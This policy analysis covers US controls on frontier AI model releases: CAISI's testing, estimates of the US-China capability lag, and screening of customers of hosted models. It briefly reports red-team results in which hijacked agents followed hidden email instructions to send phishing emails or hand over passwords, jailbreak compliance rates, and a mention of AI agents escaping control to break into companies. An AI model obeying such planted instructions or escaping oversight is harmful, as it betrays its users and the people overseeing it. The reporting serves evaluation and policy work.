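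Lowering the threshold for holding a model back lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more safe ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If officials think releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as needlessly holding back a safe one, they should hold a model back whenever they put the chance that it is dangerous above one in eleven. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, they should hold it back only when that chance is above one in two.

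The ratio differs between hosted and open-weight models. A developer that discovers a false pass in a hosted model can still add safeguards or restrict accounts, though it can't undo attacks that have already happened. It can't take these steps for open weights that others have downloaded, so a lower threshold makes sense for open-weight models, but the order puts both kinds of model in one category.

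### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI was testing frontier models well before the order. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not cover other frontier developers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

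The agreements of 5 May 2026, which added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow CAISI to test models before release and re-examine them afterwards, which is useful when new attack tools appear. Some testing can take place in classified facilities. Evaluators from other agencies take part and give their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes.

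NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. That is substantial experience for a small agency, but the number alone is not enough to judge how thorough the evaluations were or whether any led a developer to delay or change a model. NIST describes the aims as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements.

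Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the May agreements from its website. The address produced an error message on 11 May and later redirected visitors to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not immediately answer questions about the removal. There is no sign that it affected the testing.

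The agency's leadership changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days before officials reportedly pushed him out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then ran CAISI as well, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

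### The limits of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's account of the Journal's story. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

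The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. These fears have some basis, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a test network could help an attacker, and even a score alone shows which model is worth stealing. But evaluators can leave out the methods and still publish their main findings, so the fears are a better reason to edit the reports than to stop them.

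The sources also described a contest over who does the testing. They saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause.

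Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd welcomed the NSA's part in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He wrote that researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

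Budd relied on the Journal's story, so his letter does not independently confirm it. The Associated Press later supplied better evidence, finding in November that the agency had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026). CAISI had, however, published findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July. Perhaps officials were more willing to let it discuss Chinese models than American ones. That would keep the weaknesses of American products out of the news, but leave outsiders with only half of the comparison they need to judge a restriction.

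The White House also asked the agency's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to Associated Press reporting in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Testers in the Commerce Department can more easily report unwelcome results about a favoured company's model than testers who answer to the White House. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer records for Congress or a court to examine.

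### The unpublished framework

Officials met the deadline for the voluntary framework. In early August, a White House official said that it was complete and that talks about the next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc. The announcement came a few weeks after AI agents escaped control and broke into real companies, and it described the tests as assessments of offensive hacking ability. The White House did not publish the framework. Members of Congress were already attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret* (Tucker, 2026).

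Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the case on 3 September, along with the allegation that the secrecy could hide corruption. That remains an allegation, but even honest officials can't easily prove that they chose fairly if they decide in private which companies get the best models first.

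The suit quickly led the government to hand over documents, totaling 132 pages by 15 September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that they revealed only a small part of the framework. The two sides also reached an agreement that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

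The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News (2026) found. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on 29 September the White House issued another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. Two weeks later, policy writers were still treating the June framework as current. On 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed basic facts the public did not know, such as which models the framework covers and who may read it.

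Conner also wondered whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The question had come up in practice in September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order's text contradicts this, but a company that is uncomfortable releasing a model until officials have seen it is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. It may even be worse off in one respect, because a licence applicant can usually read the rules and appeal against a refusal, while the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

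### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the procedure for giving the NSA's director authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. No qualified outsider is involved who could catch a mistake. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, for example, the director will consistently misjudge models even when applying it correctly.

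The order's wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's authority goes. Under one sentence, the agencies create the benchmark, determine the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. The federation takes this to cover both the threshold and the decision on each model. Budd read it as the power to decide when to share the results, and thought the agencies would set the threshold together. The unpublished framework may settle the point. Even on the narrowest reading, the NSA helps design the test, so the criticism still applies, though less strongly.

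To fix this, the federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and people who understand both AI and hacking. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the laboratories already have the staff and the contracts.

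It also recommends that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital group could then see whether it qualified and what it would have to improve.

The laboratories would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. They already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, and the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could probably catch a technical error, such as a badly built test network, but they seem less likely to tell their main customer publicly that a threshold served a political purpose. Publishing the criteria for partners would cost less and help more people, since it exposes no attack methods.

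The clearest official basis for secrecy is the order, which makes the benchmark classified. Secrecy also makes practical sense, because publishing tasks based on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hacking would reveal what the agency knows. Published tasks also end up in training data, so a model can then score well from memory. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

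These reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks and the threshold, but not to the framework, which the order does not classify. Parts of the framework may contain companies' trade secrets, which the government has promised to protect. It could remove those and still publish who may submit a model, how long each step takes, how a partner qualifies and whether a developer can ask for a second review.

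## Comparing US models with what adversaries already have

Withholding an American model deprives an adversary of, at most, the difference in capability between that model and the best one it can get elsewhere. Officials need to know how large this gap is and, because Chinese developers keep catching up, how long it will last. CAISI has published comparisons of American and Chinese models since 2025, and H.R. 9363 would make such comparisons a statutory duty.

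Testers give the American and Chinese models the same tasks, tools and budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They then find the earliest American model that did as well as the Chinese one. The number of months between the two releases is the capability lag. A lag of six months means that the Chinese model is about as good as the best American model was six months before the Chinese model's release.

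### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, following an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies, as well as public ones. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on nearly all the benchmarks. The lead was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

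The size of the lead depended heavily on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent and V3.1 scored 89.0, according to figures CAISI published that December. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and V3.1 scored 40. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 46.9, so most of the American lead on that test came from GPT-5.

CAISI also tested how well the models resisted hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions, and in the simulation some of them sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past refusals, that model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests,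 compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These results are a good reason for a bank not to use DeepSeek, but they're little help in deciding whether to withhold American models. A hacker would rather have a model that answers malicious requests, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The evaluation had other weaknesses. Its key findings measured the American lead in tasks solved, not months, so readers couldn't tell from them how long a restriction would be useful. The claim that DeepSeek cost more to use was based on a comparison with only one American model, and by May 2026 CAISI was reporting that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". The scores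 may well be right, but an agency has extra reason to let others check its work when its superiors are hoping for a particular answer.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

### Turning scores into months

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, CAISI did report a lag, of about eight months. It adapted a method from school testing called item response theory, which uses a set of exam results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are AI models. If model *i* has ability θ_i and task *j* has difficulty δ_j, the chance that the model solves the task is

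p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60 percent of the time.

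CAISI then plots the best American and Chinese models by release date and measures how many months separate the two trends. V4 Pro performed at the same level as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

CAISI sensibly committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick those that made DeepSeek look bad, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure that it was running the model properly. The weak point is the single ability score, which averages over very different skills. V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems on one mathematics test but only 32 percent of a set of hard hacking challenges, a figure CAISI estimated from a sample of the tasks. Hacking makes up just a fifth of the overall score, so an official who is worried about hacking needs a separate number for it.

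CAISI calculated one in July for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Beijing company, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall, but level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking. It was still well behind the newest American models on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws from the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and scores how far it gets towards taking control of the machine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent, and Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, scored 57.2 percent.

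CAISI ran these capability tests with the American models' outer layer of safeguards switched off. An adversary with an ordinary account would face those safeguards and get less out of the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused when testers set it to work building exploits. The practical gap between using an American account and downloading a model may therefore be smaller than the gap in test scores.

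Moonshot's Kimi K3 came next. In the joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute that NIST published on 23 July, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored nearly three points lower in CAISI's own report that month, so small differences on this benchmark shouldn't count for much. It is more telling that K3 never reached the last stage, in which a model runs its own code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

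The two institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, an imitation company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. On average, K3 got to step 17 of 32 and the leading American models got to step 28.5, but one of K3's ten attempts completed all 32. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows that K3 could take over a small, badly protected company by itself once someone had let it in. In July 2026, American models still had a clear lead for a restriction to protect, above all in writing the most serious exploits.

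### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, much of that gap had gone. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It is the same basic model as K3 with much more trial-and-error training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Those are the developer's own figures, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis also gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index, as Willison (2026) noted at the launch in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

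Moonshot noticed during training that the model was also getting better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then measured the effect with an internal test that gives the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to write an attack that runs code on the machine. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version.

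Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had scored 33 percent on the hacking test. Removing the material lowered the newer model's score from 90.5 to 81 percent, which undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is probably because writing an exploit is mostly difficult programming, and a company can't remove programming skill from a model it wants to sell to programmers. The 81 percent is limited evidence, since Moonshot designed the test and the model got a hint that a hacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have. But Moonshot presumably still has the version that scored 90.5 percent, and a Chinese security agency could ask for it.

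On 8 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published independent evidence in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026). It tested the models on three new imitation networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 and never refused a task, but neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

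Mythos 5 is one of the two models for which the Commerce Department required a licence on 12 June. Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi's weights was 145 days later. Even if the department had kept the requirement and enforced it perfectly, it would have denied adversaries this kind of attack for less than five months.

GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is another open model that can do this work. Developers of the Firefox browser publish security repairs in the source code before users receive the update, and each repair shows where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

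### Why estimates of the lag differ

Published estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. Estimates often differ for the same model, as they do for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second estimate below comes from the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches open models with older closed ones that have the same Artificial Analysis score.

| Who made the estimate | What the model had to do | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
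|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks of the company's own choice | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | The general tests in the Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | A long attack on an imitation network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |

The size of the measured gap depends largely on the choice of benchmark. Questions from public benchmarks end up in training data, and developers also work on the skills that well-known benchmarks reward. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private that has models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months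 behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

Distillation can have a similar effect. A model that has learned from a stronger model's answers may do very well on questions that resemble them but poorly on long tasks, where it has to notice its own mistakes and change its approach. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than its general scores implied. V4 Pro's results also get worse as the hacking tasks get longer, although that alone doesn't prove it was distilled from another model.

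The lag also grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model comes out, and then drops suddenly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December, after several new American releases, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article also reports that Kimi reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. This is consistent with the wider gap, because the 93 days are counted from an older American model, while the points are measured against the best models of December. Kimi is among the strongest open-weight models on a separate measure, the Progress Index, according to EconoTimes.

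An average over several months smooths out these jumps. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in data running to May that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Neither Epoch's index nor the Intelligence Index mainly measures hacking, and none of the ten tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* is devoted to it. For a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks, AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a better guide, and AISI found in December that this gap had broadly held.

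Unreleased models complicate all of these estimates. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and AISI points out that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's best. If the government is considering withholding a model that nobody outside the company has used, it has to measure the lag from that model, and the lag will usually be longer. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and a Chinese intelligence service may be able to use them long before CAISI can download them.

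Computing power matters as well, because a country benefits little from a model if it can't run enough copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, according to *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the Moonshot AI page where anyone can download it. Storing them at one byte each fills the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and running the model takes more memory still. A hacking unit can easily afford that. Providing the model to every ministry, factory and programmer in China would take vastly more chips, and the chip shortage that Feith described to the Senate would slow that rollout. The lag may therefore be a few months for a small group of hackers but much longer for the whole economy.

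### How long denial lasts

An adversary can get round a restriction by waiting for an equal foreign model or by getting hold of the restricted one. If the equal model arrives after *L* months and the restricted model leaks after *T* months, denial lasts for *D* months, where

D = min(L, T)

If *L* = 7, the upper end of AISI's estimate, and *T* = 2, denial lasts two months. The foreign model's arrival in the seventh month doesn't shorten that period, because the adversary already has the American model by then.

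| L: months until an equal model | T: months until a leak | D: months of denial |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |

Denial ends when the US model leaks or when China builds a comparable one, whichever comes first, so the government should find out which that is before spending money. Suppose the leak would come in month 2 and the Chinese model in month 7. Tighter chip controls that delay the Chinese model to month 10 gain nothing, while better security that delays the leak to month 5 gains three months. Once the US model is secure past month 7, chip controls can extend denial and further security can't, although the developer may want it for other reasons.

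Nobody knows *T* in advance, and using its average overstates how long denial lasts. Suppose *L* is 7 months and the leak is equally likely to come after 2 months or after 12. Denial lasts 2 months in the first case and 7 in the second, an average of 4.5 months. Using the average *T*, which is 7 months, would give 7 months of denial.

The government can also end the denial itself. The licence requirement of June 2026 lasted only 18 days.

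The calculation leaves out the scale of use. It treats one stolen password and a complete copy of the weights as the same kind of leak, but the password may serve a handful of people for a week, while the weights serve as many as the adversary has chips for. If the leak allows the adversary a fraction *s* of the use it would like, the denial is worth

T + (1 − s)(L − T)

months of complete denial. With *L* = 7, *T* = 2 and a few stolen accounts that cover 5 percent of what the adversary wants, this comes to 6.75 months. With stolen weights and plenty of chips, *s* is 1 and the result falls back to 2. Even the 6.75 may be too generous, because an intelligence service will spend its 5 percent on the most valuable targets.

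Five months are also far more valuable if banks and hospitals use them to repair their software.

Finally, *L* depends on what the adversary wants to do. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos 5 at breaking into AISI's imitation networks, but AISI planted the flaws in those networks. If Kimi is worse than Mythos at finding unknown flaws in real software, the time until an adversary has an equal model for its most dangerous use is longer than five months, and testers would have to measure that skill separately to learn how much longer.

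## Screening the customers of hosted models

Officials may want to block a Chinese intelligence service from using a model for a few months while millions of other people go on using it. The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model, then has to distinguish the intelligence service from other users based on the little that customers reveal about themselves over the internet.

### What each check can establish

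Most companies start by screening customers by country. They can refuse connections from internet addresses in places they don't serve. OpenAI's published list of supported countries leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and in July 2024 the company began blocking requests to its programming interface from places not on the list. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that companies based in the same four countries could not use Anthropic's commercial services either. Country blocks are cheap and don't require customers to prove their identity. But they can
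 stop an American visiting Shanghai on business and fail to stop a Chinese officer who uses a VPN.

A payment card gives the provider a name, a billing address and the country of the customer's bank. But the payer may not be the person using the model, and users of free services don't enter a card. An identity document is stronger evidence and can establish nationality. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its API. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verifies the organisation and not each user, so a firm with 3,000 employees may have only one verified administrator.

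After a customer signs up, the company can use software to monitor the account for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to hack into a bank or a sudden jump in the number of requests. Monitoring can reveal that a thief has taken over an honest customer's account, which a passport check at sign-up can't. However, it works only once somebody has started using the model, and it requires the company to scan, and sometimes read, what its customers write.

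### Anthropic's rule on ownership

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its country rule to cover ownership. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The company now bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

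Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what its employees want or where they work. A subsidiary might also build products that eventually serve the military, or use Claude's answers to train a competing model. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership, and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

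The rule is hard to apply when one company controls another without owning most of it. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36 percent, which is under the limit, but the Beijing company controls the Dubai company, which controls the Singapore firm. Anthropic's general wording about control suggests that the company would bar the Singapore firm. The same wording could cover a 30 percent shareholder with the right to appoint most of the directors.

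To apply the rule, Anthropic also has to know who owns its customers. When a large company negotiates a contract, Anthropic can ask who owns it. But a five-person firm may sign up online with a card without speaking to anyone, and in many countries no public register lists its owners. The rule therefore works best against large, well-known companies, which are the least likely to lie. It covers organisations, not individuals, so a Chinese engineer at a German carmaker can still use Claude at work.

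### Why most flagged accounts belong to honest people

Adversaries are a tiny share of customers, so even an accurate check mostly flags honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them run by adversaries, and its software flags 95 percent of the hostile accounts and 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag 950 hostile accounts and 49,995 honest ones, so under 2 percent of the flagged accounts would be hostile.

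In general, if a share π of all accounts is hostile, and the software flags a share *s* of the hostile accounts and a share *f* of the honest ones, the hostile share of the flagged accounts is

*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

When π is as small as one in 10,000, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *s*. If the software caught every hostile account, the share of flagged accounts that are hostile would still be just under 2 percent. If the software instead made a tenth as many false accusations, that share would rise to 16 percent.

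A second check helps a great deal. Suppose trained staff examine every flagged account, correctly identifying 90 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly confirming 2 percent of the honest ones as hostile.

| | Hostile accounts | Honest accounts | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the software's check | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| After the staff's check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

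Now nearly half of the accounts the company would close are hostile. But the staff have wrongly cleared 95 hostile accounts and looked through the messages or documents of almost 50,000 honest people, about 58 for every hostile account they found. If each review takes half an hour, 50 reviewers need about 64 working days, or three months. A customer whose account stays frozen that long has probably gone to a competitor. The company could leave accounts open during the review, but then hostile users can keep using the model too. Hiring 500 reviewers would cut the wait to less than seven working days, but the payroll would be ten times as large.

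The second check also has to use different evidence from the first. If the software flags people for using a VPN and the reviewers then treat the VPN as suspicious, many honest users will fail both checks for the same reason. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 40 percent of the honest accounts instead of 2 percent, only about 4 percent of the accounts they confirmed would be hostile.

When so few flagged accounts are hostile, closing them all is a bad policy. A milder response, such as asking for identification or sending a risky request to a less capable model, harms honest customers much less. OpenAI similarly slows or blocks some hacking requests, or passes them to a fallback model.

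Adversaries can also try again with new accounts. If the software has a 95 percent chance of catching each hostile account, and the attempts are independent, someone who opens 14 accounts has about an even chance that at least one goes undetected. Making each new account expensive to obtain is therefore worthwhile, even if the check gets no more accurate.

### Verified access for cyber work

A developer can keep its models' most sensitive abilities switched off by default and screen only the customers who apply to use them, rather than all its customers. Suppose 20,000 people apply for access to a hacking model and 200 of them are hostile. The same software, with the same error rates, would flag 190 hostile applicants and 99 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. The improvement comes entirely from the higher share of adversaries among the applicants. Applicants also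 expect questions, so identity checks intrude less on them than on ordinary customers.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations must state on a form who they are and how they intend to use the models, and accept additional contract terms.

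By November 2026 the programme was called Daybreak and had two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's help page, approved Blue users get fewer refusals from two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but only Red users get fewer refusals from the more powerful Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red access and a separate approval. Organisations that use it through the programming interface must connect from approved internet addresses. Approved users still get some refusals.

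Since 1 October 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves to OpenAI that the person signing in has it with them. Nobody can copy the secret stored on the key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. The key addresses a weakness of identity checks, which establish who opened an account but not who is using it now. It doesn't help if the approved person is dishonest or lends somebody the key.

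This protection also makes access harder for honest users. They need a paid plan as well as the key. Someone who loses their usual ways of signing in has to wait 48 hours to recover the account, and may lose it for good without a recovery code. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so a hospital's security specialist in an excluded country can't join, however trustworthy they are. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or tell the applicant what the checks found. This secrecy makes it harder for an adversary to learn what to fake next time, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding and correcting mistakes.

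Such mistakes happen. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and apologised. Those users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't published how many people this affected or how many applicants it wrongly rejects, so nobody outside the company can repeat the hypothetical calculation above with Daybreak's real figures.

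### Resellers and front companies

All these checks examine the account holder. A reseller buys access and sells it on, so the developer knows the reseller but perhaps none of the people who send the requests. Britain's NCSC found that such resale was helping attackers in autumn 2026. A reseller's account also mixes the work of many people, which makes one person's behaviour harder to pick out. Closing the account to stop an attacker also cuts off honest customers, who may not know they were breaking the developer's terms.

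A front company is a real business, with a registration number and a bank account, that acts for somebody it does not name. Its documents can be genuine, so better forgery detection won't help. The developer would need to know who gives the company its instructions, and documents seldom show this. Monitoring may help if the company's requests don't match its business, as when a small travel agency asks for help with industrial control systems.

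The trade in rented computing power has the same weakness. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. A seller that checks only the company signing the contract would find a customer in Singapore. The seller also has to ask whom that company supplies, which the company has a commercial reason not to disclose.

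### Government rules on cloud customers

For years the government left such checks mostly to the companies. BIS, the export control bureau, held in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. It took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models departed sharply from this approach.

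According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024 that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and of their "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own them. Mayer Brown (2024) compared the scheme to the customer checks that banks have long carried out. The proposal would also have let the department restrict dealings with people or places involved in hacking through American cloud services, and required cloud companies to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models.

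Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) explains that the proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. It would have required identification from someone renting a server to run DeepSeek, but probably not from someone asking ChatGPT a question. Making resellers do the checks was a sensible way to deal with intermediaries, although it would have relied on foreign firms to turn away paying customers.

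The Biden administration left office without making the proposal final. The proposal rested on two executive orders. Trump later revoked one, the order on AI. The other, from January 2021, concerns hackers who use American cloud services, so it could still support the identity checks. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill suggests that no compulsory scheme was in force by then.

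Congress has also considered extending export law to remote use. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. As of its June update, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no action after 13 January. Senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, arguing that existing law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

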